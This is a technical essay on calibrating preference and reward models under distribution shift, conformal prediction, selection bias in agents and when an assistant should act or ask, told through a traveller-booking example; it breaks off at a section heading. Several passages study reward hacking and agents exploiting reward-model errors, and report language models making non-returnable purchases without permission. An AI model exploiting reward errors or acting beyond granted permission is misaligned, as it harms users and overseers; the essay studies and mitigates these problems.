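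Without such a column, the evidence has to come from new choices. Suppose the traveller chooses between the seven-hour train and the €200 flight three times and flies each time. The probability of this is 2% under the old reward function and 86% under the new tastes. If the choice were instead between the five-hour train for €80 and a €140 flight, the probabilities would be 9% and 63%, so three flights would be weaker evidence of a change. An assistant can therefore track how improbable recent choices were under its model, but how soon this reveals a change depends on which choices come up. A correction, such as cancelling a train the assistant has just booked, is the same kind of evidence. A message that mentions the baby would reveal the change sooner than either.

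A run of surprising flights may mean that the traveller's tastes have changed, but a rail strike or a feature missing from the model would produce the same choices. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies how to recalibrate language models that act as judges when they move to a new subject, likewise does not conclude that the relation between inputs and correct labels has changed merely because one attempt to correct for new inputs has failed. The best evidence of a change in the traveller's tastes is a reversal in a familiar situation, such as refusing a train they used to take at the same price.

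Purchase records alone can make tastes look less stable than they are. *MEMOIR* (2026), a recommendation method, divides Amazon reviews of electronics and clothing into periods and finds that in every period the typical user reviews only items they had not reviewed before. The paper cites this and similar figures as confirmation that changing preferences are the dominant pattern. But few people buy the same headphones twice, so someone whose tastes never changed would produce the same figure.

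### Good calibration on familiar data does not carry over

Most of the evidence on calibration under shift concerns option shifts. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and online advertisements, then tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The correct labels did not change, since a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

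Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortion increased. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not predict good calibration on distorted data. This was clearest with temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. (In a Bradley–Terry model, this is equivalent to scaling all the weights by the same factor.) It worked well on ordinary and slightly distorted images, but its ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew, because a number chosen to correct overconfidence on familiar images may not suit unfamiliar ones. Ensembles of ten networks performed best in most of the tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When inputs belonged to none of the training classes, such as letters shown to a network trained on handwritten digits, most methods still gave confident answers.

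The advertising test was the closest to a preference model. It used 37 million records of whether somebody clicked on an advertisement. Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the categorical features with random values to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling then did worse than no adjustment, as measured by the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. Ensembles did best on that measure until the researchers had replaced more than 60% of the values, when dropout overtook them.

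Newer methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly written solution will lead to a correct answer. Before calibration, the models consistently overestimated this chance, especially when a weak language model was writing the solution. Standard calibration methods did poorly on competition problems unlike the ones used for calibration, but the paper's fine-tuning method brought the average error close to zero. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to give better confidence estimates for mathematics problems. The improvement carried over to science and trivia questions, though the paper still describes calibration on unfamiliar data as challenging. Both studies used questions with known right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences.

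### Why mild unfamiliarity is the dangerous range

LeVine and colleagues measured a reward model's calibration directly, in the same experiments with translated summaries that they used to test the energy score. The last column of the table is the sum of their accuracy and ECE figures. This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident in every group of predictions, because ECE is then average confidence minus accuracy.

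| Translated part | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

When the responses were in another language, accuracy fell by more than six percentage points, but the implied confidence fell by only about one. With translated prompts, confidence fell more than accuracy, which is why the expected calibration error (ECE) improved.

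LeVine and colleagues also varied the degree of unfamiliarity by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random, with increasing probability. When the responses were mildly garbled, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, and calibration was at its worst. With heavier garbling, confidence fell closer to accuracy, until calibration was better than on ordinary summaries. The translated responses behaved like responses with about 15% of their words altered, which is mild garbling.

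A mildly unfamiliar option still has many of the features that produced large reward gaps in training, so the model keeps predicting large gaps even though those features are now a worse guide to what people prefer. Mildly unfamiliar options are also the hardest to detect. In the same tests, the energy score identified heavily altered responses more easily than lightly altered ones. An agent considering a mildly unfamiliar action may therefore get a confident prediction and no warning that the action is unfamiliar.

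The recovery at the far end is only partly reassuring because, as LeVine and colleagues warn, the original preference may no longer hold once both summaries are badly garbled. If either summary is then equally likely to be preferred, good calibration only means that the model predicts close to 50%. The experiments also cover only one reward model and one dataset.

A simple model of the traveller would not recover in this way either. A linear reward function produces larger gaps in reward between options as they move further from the record. The traveller's fitted function gives a 30-hour coach for €40 a chance of about one in 100,000 of being chosen over a three-hour flight for €140.

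A better test under shift might check the bounds around a prediction, since these can contain the true value even when the prediction is wrong. *RewardUQ* defines a measure that averages the amount by which lower bounds exceed the true preference rate or upper bounds fall below it. But a model can score well on this measure with very wide bounds, so a test would have to report their width too.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

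Conformal prediction allows a precise statement about shift in terms of the total variation distance d between two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. Here, a case is a pair of options and the traveller's choice between them, so d measures both option shifts and taste changes.

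Once the builders have set the threshold q from the held-out choices, "the next choice scores at most q" is an event. Its probabilities before and after the shift can differ by at most d. Before the shift, that probability is at least 1 − α on average over the calibration sets the builders might have drawn. Therefore

coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − α − d

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short derivation of this kind.

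With the new job, choices between long trips rise from 20% to 80% of all choices, so d is 0.6 and a 90% target guarantees only 30% coverage. The actual loss of coverage is often smaller. For example, if the prediction sets cover 94% of choices between short trips and 74% of choices between long ones, coverage falls from 90% to 78%.

A change in taste can reduce coverage by the full distance. The traveller's threshold of 0.69 admits only options with a predicted chance of at least 31%, so the prediction set for the seven-hour train and the €200 flight contains only the train. The birth of the child creates a distance of 0.68 for that pair, and coverage drops by 68 percentage points, from 73% to 5%.

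In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in a different setting. Their method trains a language model on several sampled answers to each question and uses conformal thresholds to decide when to stop sampling. They trained and calibrated it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a coverage target of 88%, and then tested it on other questions. Their version of the bound subtracts another half a percentage point because the calibration set is finite.

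| Test questions | Estimated distance | Lower bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems, as in calibration | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Harder mixed mathematics | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage fell steadily as the questions became less familiar but stayed above the bound each time. This is weak support for relying on such a bound in practice, because the distances are estimated from three summary features, including how often the model solves a question. The distance between summaries can be far smaller than the distance between the questions themselves. Graduate science questions don't occur among school mathematics problems, so the true distance in the last row is probably close to 1. Correia and Louizos consider it impractical to estimate d without knowing the two densities.

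At a distance of 1, the bound guarantees nothing. If none of the held-out choices involved a night train and all the new ones do, the probability that a choice involves a night train goes from 0 to 1, so d is 1. With a 90% target, the lower bound on coverage is −10%, which any coverage satisfies. If only 5% of new choices involve a night train and the rest are distributed as before, d is 0.05 and the bound is 85%. But this bound is on marginal coverage, which is averaged over all new choices, so it guarantees nothing about the choices that involve night trains.

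Coverage can hold even when the bound is empty. Correia and Louizos point out that a shift affects coverage only through the scores. If every new trip is with an airline that the traveller has never used and doesn't care about, the new options don't overlap with the old ones, but the scores are distributed as before. But to confirm this, the builders would need some of the traveller's choices on the new airline.

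### Reweighting the old choices

If only the options have changed, the builders can make the held-out choices resemble the new ones by weighting them. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each held-out choice by the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x among new options) / (density of x among old options)

The new choice's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and gives it weight w(x). The threshold is the smallest score such that held-out choices scoring at or below it make up at least 1 − α of the total weight. If the ratio is correct, average coverage returns to at least 1 − α.

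They tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after one. Weighting by the true ratio restored coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between trials because the weighting relied heavily on a few cases. A common formula for the number of equally weighted cases that a weighted sample is worth is

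n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose the builders held out 20 of the traveller's choices from before the new job, 16 between short trips and 4 between long ones. Short trips now get a weight of 0.25 and long ones a weight of 4, so the 20 choices provide about as much information as six equally weighted ones. For a new long trip, the infinite score has a weight of 4 out of 24, or 17%. This exceeds the 10% error rate, so the threshold is infinite. The correction therefore restores coverage for long trips only by including both options in the prediction set, which doesn't predict which one the traveller will choose.

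Computing the density ratio for a kind of option that never occurred before requires dividing by zero. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that anything that can occur after the shift was also possible before it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* lists the same condition, along with unchanged labels for each input. The guarantee therefore does not cover actions outside the support of the past choices.

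Software will usually return a number anyway. Builders often don't know the true ratio, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old options from new ones. If the classifier has no column for overnight travel, a night train gets the same ratio as an otherwise identical day train. If it has one, the night train's ratio depends mainly on how strongly the builders penalise large weights in the classifier.

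Related methods handle a change in the mix of known groups when nobody has measured the new mix. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability λₖ that a new case belongs to group k. If group k has nₖ held-out cases, of which mₖ(q) score at most q, they choose the smallest q for which

Σ λₖ mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

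On 100 mixtures of photographs from 26 groups, this method kept coverage close to the 95% target, while standard conformal prediction fell short on some mixtures and overshot on others. A threshold set for the hardest group always met the target but gave far more coverage than necessary. Another version, which needs no group labels, keeps the calibration cases most similar to the new case and weights them by similarity. It reached the target for most mixtures.

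The calibration data must include enough examples from each of these groups. With four held-out long trips, the left-hand side for a new long trip cannot exceed 4/5, so no finite threshold reaches 90%. A similarity method would still select the most similar past trips for a night train, even if none were very similar.

Reweighting cannot correct for a change in taste. The method uses only the options from the new period, which are the same as before the child's birth, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not move. Correia and Louizos's method, which learns its weights from unlabelled new cases, has the same limitation. It relies on the actual outcome's score lying between the lowest and highest scores of the possible outcomes. For the seven-hour train and the €200 flight, those limits are 0.27 and 0.73 whatever the traveller now prefers.

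In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) explain that reweighting by density is generally not enough when the probabilities of the labels given the input can change. They altered images of handwritten digits and added increasing amounts of noise. With a target of 80%, thresholds from the original images covered 72%, 37% and 24% of cases at three noise levels. Thresholds from labelled noisy images kept coverage near 80%, but the average prediction set grew from 0.8 digits to 5.5 of the ten possible digits at the highest noise level.

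The paper's own method needs no new labels. It uses the classifier's predictions as labels for the noisy images, but substitutes random labels where the classifier is uncertain. This raised coverage to 90%, 76% and 53%. The method would be a poor choice for the traveller, because the old reward function would label the seven-hour train as the preferred option and then seem accurate when tested against that label.

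### Remedies that use new choices

Every other remedy requires some of the person's new choices. The table compares them with reweighting.

| Remedy | What it needs | After an option shift | After a taste change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Many unlabelled new options, of kinds already in the record | Restores average coverage | Has no effect |
| Adjusting the threshold online | The outcome of each prediction | Restores coverage on average over time | Does the same, after some misses |
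| Discounting old choices | A rule for how quickly choices go out of date | Discards evidence that is still valid | Follows the new tastes with a lag |
| Auditing | Enough new choices to train and calibrate a second model | Finds where the old model fails | Finds where the old model fails |

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold online. It leaves the preference model alone and changes the error rate used to compute the next threshold:

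αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the last prediction set left out the actual choice and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Two misses in a row lower it from 0.1 to 0.01. With 19 held-out choices, a prediction set must contain both options to guarantee an error rate below 0.05, so the next eight sets contain both. After those eight hits the rate reaches 0.05, and the assistant returns to one-option sets from the same outdated reward function.

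The method has a guarantee that doesn't depend on exchangeability. The working error rate cannot drift far below 0, because the sets then contain every option and cannot miss, or far above 1, because they are then empty and always miss. Adding up the updates shows that after T choices, the actual miss rate differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ) / (γT)

With γ = 0.05, this is 4.75 percentage points after 400 choices, but 47.5 points after 40. The guarantee covers only the average over time, not any one kind of trip.

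Discounting older feedback changes the preference model itself. *ODIN* (2025), a system that recommends database queries, describes the usual methods: keep only a sliding window of recent feedback, let the influence of older feedback decay gradually, or adjust the preferences by hand. Suppose each of the traveller's bookings counts for 90% as much as the one after it. Seven bookings after the birth, the new bookings make up just over half the total weight. Without discounting, reaching half would take forty.

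Discounting older choices loses evidence. In the earlier example with twenty price choices and twenty time choices, it reduces the total weight of the forty choices to about ten. If the two kinds alternated, the standard deviation for one unit of price rises from 0.41 to 0.67. That increase is appropriate if the weight on price might have changed, but it throws away useful evidence if only the weight on time did. Discounting also leaves little evidence about rare experiences, since a single night train from thirty bookings ago would count as 4% of a choice.

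It would be better to forget only what has changed. *PEARL* (2026) is designed to do this by adapting to prediction errors. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users reversed over three rounds and then stayed fixed. Every method tested, including PEARL's, earned sharply lower rewards while preferences were changing. The information gathered in those rounds improved rewards only after preferences had settled. The paper does not test tastes that keep changing indefinitely, which it describes as unrealistic.

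*PREFER* (2026), which tailors summaries of product reviews to a user, shows a similar lag. When the simulated user's interest moved from one aspect of a product to another, both versions of the system adapted slowly because feedback arrives only after each interaction. The version that chose its material partly at random recovered better, which hints that a system may also have trouble when its own selections determine what it can learn.

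Auditing uses new choices to learn where the old model goes wrong. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old model and trains a second one, the audit model, to predict whether the old model's top prediction is correct. The audit model's inputs can include the old model's confidence, disagreement within an ensemble and the distance from the training data. Part of the new labelled data is used to train the audit model, and the rest is used for ordinary conformal calibration, which guarantees average coverage on the new distribution.

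If there are two options and the audit model estimates that the old model's prediction is right with probability r, the predicted option gets probability r and the other gets 1 − r. After the child's birth, an audit model could learn that the old model is right only 5% of the time when it predicts that the traveller will choose a seven-hour train over a much shorter flight. The flight would then get 95%. Unlike reweighting or a novelty detector, this method can correct for a taste change, because it compares predictions with what the traveller did.

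Zhou and colleagues tested auditing on simulated data and on two sets of images. In one test, the old model had learned to recognise tumours from one hospital's images, and 10% of the new images came from another hospital. Every method reached 90% coverage on average, since each used new labels for calibration. Standard conformal prediction covered too few of the cases where the old model was unreliable. Auditing raised coverage for those cases while keeping the prediction sets small. Retraining the old model produced sets that were too large and did not distinguish reliable cases from unreliable ones.

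The smallest of these experiments used 200 new labels, and Zhou and colleagues name very small datasets as the method's main limitation. Fayyazi and colleagues recalibrate every 50 training steps to keep up with a changing language model, which is practical because a program can verify each answer. At one booking a month, however, the traveller would need more than 16 years to supply 200 labels. The builders could train the audit model on other travellers who have recently had children, but calibrating the new prediction sets for a 90% target would still take at least nine of this traveller's own choices, or nine months.

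## When the agent picks the action its model rates highest

An agent can make its own predictions unreliable even if the person's situation and tastes stay the same, because it compares many actions and proposes the one with the highest estimated reward. When the actions are of similar quality, the model usually overestimates the reward of the one proposed.

### Ten equally good flights

Suppose ten flights would suit the traveller equally well, so each has a true reward of 0. The model's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten is too high 99.9% of the time, and by 0.77 on average. If the alternative is a train with a reward of 0, a gap of 0.77 implies a 68% chance that the traveller picks the flight, when the true chance is 50%. With 100 equally good flights, the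 average overestimate is 1.25 and the implied chance is 78%.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. People who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the paper's simulation and confirms that the overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If the ten flights' true rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, for instance, the average overestimate falls from 0.77 to 0.34. The selected flight then has an average true reward of 1.38, compared with 1.54 for the best of the ten, so picking the top-rated flight is still a good choice.

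A correct Bayesian posterior already accounts for selection. In the last example, the posterior mean of each reward is 0.8 times the estimate, and for the top-rated flight this averages 1.38, which matches its true reward. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Smith and Winkler's paper, notes that the paper uses a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn how much to shrink each estimate. But the factor of 0.8 is right only if the builders know how much true rewards vary, and they have to guess this for a kind of trip the traveller has never taken.

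Selection also favours the actions with the most uncertain reward estimates. Suppose nine of the ten equally good options are flights, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the tenth is a night train, whose estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The night train gets the highest estimate 36% of the time instead of 10%, and when it does, the model overestimates its reward by 2.1 on average.

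### A bound for any number of candidates

Afrin and Shihab bound the overestimate for an ensemble that picks the best of K candidates. If R is the ensemble's average score for the selected action and q is that action's true value, then

average of (R − q) ≤ b + √(2v log K)

where b is an offset that all the candidates share, log is the natural logarithm, and v limits how widely the ensemble's average error varies between candidates. The table sets b = 0 and v = 0.25. Its last column gives the actual overestimate when the options are equally good and their errors are independent and Gaussian.

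| Candidates | Bound on the average overestimate | Average overestimate for equally good options |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 1.62 |

The proof starts from the fact that the selected action's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates. For any positive number t, the largest error is at most log(Σ exp(t × error)) / t. The average of this expression is at most (log K)/t + tv/2, and choosing the t that minimizes this limit gives the bound. A similar argument shows that the average regret, which is how much worse the selected action is than the best candidate, is at most twice the square-root term, or 2.15 for ten candidates. The offset b drops out because it doesn't affect which candidate is selected.

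The bound assumes that, apart from the offset, the errors average zero over the kinds of candidates the agent considers, and that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v. The candidates' errors need not be independent. If the agent uses earlier scores to decide which actions to consider next, the same conditions must hold at every step, given everything it has seen so far. The bound grows slowly with K only while v stays fixed, and an agent that considers more trips will usually also consider stranger ones, for which the errors are larger.

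Builders cannot get v from disagreement within the ensemble. In the earlier example, where five members' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the bound for 100 Gaussian candidates is 2.50. Builders who estimated v from the members' disagreement and assumed their errors were independent would get a bound of 0.86.

### What happened with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five reward models on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each ensemble picked the answer it rated highest. On 120 test problems, choosing by the average score of all five models gave a correct answer 10% of the time, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging five models instead of using one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the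 overestimate.

An earlier test measured errors against a separate reward model. Averaging four models instead of using one cut the overestimate for the highest-scoring of 32 answers by 33% with one answer-writing model and by 46% with another, but regret fell by only 10% and 16%. Averaging therefore made the winning score more accurate without improving the choice much, although the comparison does not separate the effect of using more models from the effect of which models were used.

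These tests do not confirm the bound for real reward models, because Afrin and Shihab estimated v from the errors' variance without establishing that the tails were light enough. They also derived a version of the bound for scores with a limited range. This version does not need the assumption about tails, and it estimates the variance from pairs of answers. With 80 pairs, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for estimation error was about 0.61, so the resulting limit was no lower than the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They calculated that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs, far more than one traveller could supply.

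### High rewards where there is no data

The errors in the flight example were random noise around the truth. Neural networks can also assign very high rewards to situations outside their training data, and an agent that maximises reward will seek those situations out. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this with simulated preferences in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model on comparisons of an agent's behaviour while the agent learned from that model. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. If the reward model had captured the task, the new agent should have done about as well as the first.

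One test used a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway. The true reward came from staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stayed in that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. A single reward network sometimes gave a square in the outer room a higher reward than any square in the inner one. Some of the new agents did much better than the first, but almost as many earned close to nothing.

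McKinney and colleagues then averaged five networks, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons. Every new agent now did at least as well as the first agent had. The networks' false peaks were in different places, so averaging flattened them. The first agent's performance hardly changed, so watching that agent would not have revealed the fault in the single network.

A second test used a simulated running robot. When the first agent trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model performed worse, even though the number of comparisons was the same. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the better agent supplied almost only good behaviour, so the reward model had little evidence of bad behaviour. A traveller's record may have the same weakness if it contains only sensible trips. But these were simple tasks,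 and McKinney and colleagues caution that what helped here may not help at larger scale.

### Ranking by a lower bound

Averaging treats an action the same whether the members agree about it or not. A more cautious agent ranks each action by

m − βs

where m is the ensemble's mean reward gap between the action and its alternative, s is the standard deviation of that gap, and β sets how strongly the agent avoids uncertainty. In the example with nine flights and a night train, and with s equal to the true standard deviation of each error, β = 1 reduces the night train's chance of winning from 36% to 13%, and β = 2 reduces it to 3%.

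Choosing the flight with the highest lower bound still favors flights whose rewards the model overestimates. With β = 1.64, each flight's bound has a 5% chance of exceeding its true reward. For the flight with the highest bound among ten equally good flights with independent errors, that chance is 40%. Keeping it at 5% requires β = 2.57 for ten flights and 3.28 for a hundred.

Thomas Coste and colleagues compared several such rules for language models in 2023, including using the worst score in the ensemble and applying a penalty for disagreement. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, cautious rules could substantially reduce overoptimisation (higher scores but worse answers), especially when the preference labels were noisy.

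Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, used one network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's reward. While training a language model, they subtracted a multiple of an uncertainty score from the mean. With an ordinary reward model, answer quality started to fall after about 1,500 training steps. An ensemble of five delayed this slightly, and their method delayed it to about 3,000 steps. They judged quality with another reward model, trained on the other half of the same preference data, so the test would have missed errors common to both halves.

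Their uncertainty score measures how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers, so an answer with a falsely extreme reward can get a small penalty. For example, two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal, but only 0.14 if their means are 4 apart. The average score was still 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions and foreign-language text, which the training data did not cover, than on familiar chat.

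*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards where ensemble members disagree or where simulated human raters disagree. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated tasks. Its justification assumes that the average error in the reward never exceeds some increasing function of these two kinds of disagreement. In Afrin and Shihab's mathematics test, by contrast, selecting answers with a penalty for uncertainty gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the plain average, a difference well within the noise.

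Shared errors violate Singha's assumption and can make a penalty counterproductive. Suppose that every member of an ensemble overrates a 40-minute connection, giving it a mean gap of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a sound flight has a mean gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With β = 2, the scores become 2.8 and 0.2, so the penalty increases the connection's lead from 2 to 2.6, and a larger β would increase it further. The penalty removes candidates that the members disagree about, so the high-scoring candidates that remain include those that every member overrates.

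### Prediction sets for an action the model selected

Selection also invalidates the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose the builders use the traveller's ratings of trips to set a margin, and the model overestimates a random flight's rating by more than that margin only 10% of the time. If the agent chooses among ten equally good flights, the top-rated one is the one the model overestimates most, so it stays within the margin only if all ten do. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

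Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, identify two reasons why exchangeability fails. The selected action comes from a different distribution than the past options, and that distribution depends on the past choices themselves, because the builders fitted the model to them. Their method gives each past case the weight

(probability that the agent would select this option) / (probability of this option in the past data)

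To get the numerator for a past case, builders refit the model without that case but with the new one, once for each possible outcome of the new one. For forty bookings and a choice between two options, this takes 82 fits. With enough data, they can use split conformal prediction instead. The selection rule is then fixed before calibration, and the usual weighting for an option shift applies.

Both versions require the builders to know or estimate these probabilities. Like other reweighting, they cannot correct for a taste change or for a kind of option that the past data could not include. Instead of always taking the top-rated option, Fannjiang and colleagues draw options at random, with probability proportional to

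exp(λ × predicted reward)

where a larger λ favours high predictions more strongly. For example, suppose that the builders held out 20 past cases, two for each of ten flights, and that the model rates one flight 1.0 above the other nine. If the assistant proposes that flight, the new case has 5% of the total weight at λ = 0, 10.4% at λ = 1 and 30% at λ = 4. For 90% coverage, any share above 10% makes the threshold infinite, so even λ = 1 leaves the assistant with a prediction set that rules nothing out.

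Fannjiang and colleagues found the same drawback when they selected proteins by predicted brightness. The target coverage was 90%, and actual coverage stayed between 90% and about 92%, but the intervals widened as λ grew. With 96 training examples and the larger values of λ, many intervals contained every brightness value in the dataset. In a separate test on virus proteins, more than 17% of the intervals were infinite at the highest λ.

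An assistant that learns from the outcome of each booking makes selections repeatedly. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extended the weights to this case in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. The exact calculation covers every order in which the data could have arrived, so they approximate it using only the last few selections. Their method kept its target coverage over ten rounds of protein design and 70 rounds of data collection, while standard methods fell below their target. Some intervals were again infinite unless the researchers limited how strongly the agent could favour particular options.

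The agent knows its own selection probabilities, but the builders may have to estimate how often each kind of option occurred in the past, for example because a booking site chose what to display. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) uses records of an old way of choosing actions to predict the outcomes of a new one. It shows that guaranteed coverage falls by half the average absolute error in the resulting weights, so an average error of 0.2 lowers a 90% guarantee to 80%.

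All of these sets describe an action after the agent has fixed how it selects actions. If the agent uses the sets to choose between ways of selecting, the guarantee lapses again, as *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's method starts from a policy (a rule that gives each action a probability) that the builders already accept as safe. It limits how many times more likely a new policy can make any action, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the old policy books night trains 1% of the time and the new one would do so 60% of the time, a limit of five cuts the 60% to 5%, which rescaling raises to about 11%. The method raises the limit step by step and stops before the estimated rate of bad outcomes, with an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds the builders' tolerance.

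For a 5% tolerance, the allowance alone requires at least 19 past bookings, even if none of them was bad. With fewer, the assistant keeps its old policy. If the old policy never books night trains, no finite limit lets the new policy start booking them. The guarantee also includes a small extra term for how much the limit depends on any single past case. The guarantee covers the average rate of bad outcomes, and Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues warn that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

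A guarantee that holds on average still allows some calibration sets to produce a policy that is much too risky, as long as others produce a very cautious one. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the selected policy's risk within the tolerance with high probability. They estimate the most by which any candidate policy's risk could exceed its estimate, and add that margin to every candidate's estimated risk. The agent can then safely select whichever policy it prefers among those that still meet the tolerance. Raising β from 1.64 to 2.57 for ten flights follows the same principle. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, so it doesn't give a definite error rate for an assistant with forty bookings.

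## Deciding whether to act or ask, and testing that decision

Forty bookings are too few for a guarantee about the next one, but an assistant can still weigh the harm a mistake would do against the inconvenience of asking the user.

### When a question costs more than the risk

Let p be the probability that the traveller approves of a booking, M the cost of making a booking the traveller rejects, and Q the cost of a question. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M. Asking costs Q, provided the traveller's answer settles the matter. The assistant should therefore act without asking when

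(1 − p) × M < Q, or equivalently p > 1 − Q/M

With M = 20 and Q = 1, the probability of approval must exceed 95% to justify acting without asking. A refundable ticket that takes a minute to cancel might have M = 2, which lowers the threshold to 50%. If the traveller is in a meeting and Q rises to 4, the threshold when M = 20 drops from 95% to 80%.

The assistant can also do nothing, which has an expected loss of p × B, where B is what the traveller loses when the assistant skips a booking they would have approved. With B = 4 and Q = 1, this is lower than the loss from asking if p is below 25%, so the assistant should ask only when p is between 25% and 95%.

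Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 analysis of when a classifier should decline to answer. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) removed the penalty for asking questions from an agent that asks about preferences while browsing the web. The agent then asked 1.79 times as many questions, and its net benefit to the user fell.

The p in this rule is hard to estimate because people may want a trip and still not want an assistant to book it without asking. A model fitted to past bookings estimates only whether the traveller would choose the trip. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had fifteen people each play a shopper with a given profile and choose how far an agent could go without checking. Even when the item suited the shopper, the product information was complete, the price was normal and returns were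 allowed, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers.

### Why a high predicted probability is not enough

The assistant should use a cautious lower estimate of p, as in ranking by a lower bound, because the prior for a new kind of trip is a guess and picking the highest-rated action favours overestimates. If the posterior were correct, the rule would need only the posterior mean of p.

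Suppose the assistant is choosing between a seven-hour overnight train for €90 and a three-hour flight for €440. The traveller's fitted weights give the train a lead of 5 and a 99% chance of being chosen. Suppose also that a long record of day trips has reduced the standard deviations of the price weight (per €50) and the time weight (per two hours) to 0.14. By the Laplace formula, this would take about 400 bookings like the forty in the earlier example. The overnight weight still has its prior standard deviation of 1.

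| | Same train in the afternoon | Overnight train |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward gap | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.02 | 1.43 |
| Average predicted chance | 99% | 98% |
| Chance at 1.64 deviations below the mean gap | 97% | 93% |

With a 95% threshold, the assistant could book either train without asking if it used the average prediction, but only the afternoon train if it used the cautious estimate. With just forty bookings, the cautious estimate for the afternoon train would be 53%, so the assistant would have to ask about that train too.

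The cautious estimate still depends on the prior. If the builders had given the overnight weight a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the night train would also have reached 97%. The assistant therefore needs a second rule, independent of the score, to ask whenever the action lies outside the support of past choices and is hard to undo.

The builders should check support one feature at a time, because a comparison can look well supported overall when one of its features has no support. The record has removed 96% of the prior variance in the gap between the overnight train and the flight, but none of the variance that comes from night travel.

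*Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), a paper on recommendations made to AI agents, likewise argues that irreversible or high-stakes choices need human oversight even when the person's preferences are fairly clear. Language models do not reliably apply such a rule. Shimizu and colleagues tested sixteen of them on buying clothes that could not be returned. The models held back in 92% of cases under the most cautious instruction, but in 17% when told to just buy the best match. Builders would do better to enforce the rule in software that checks each purchase before it goes through.

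### One night train, four methods

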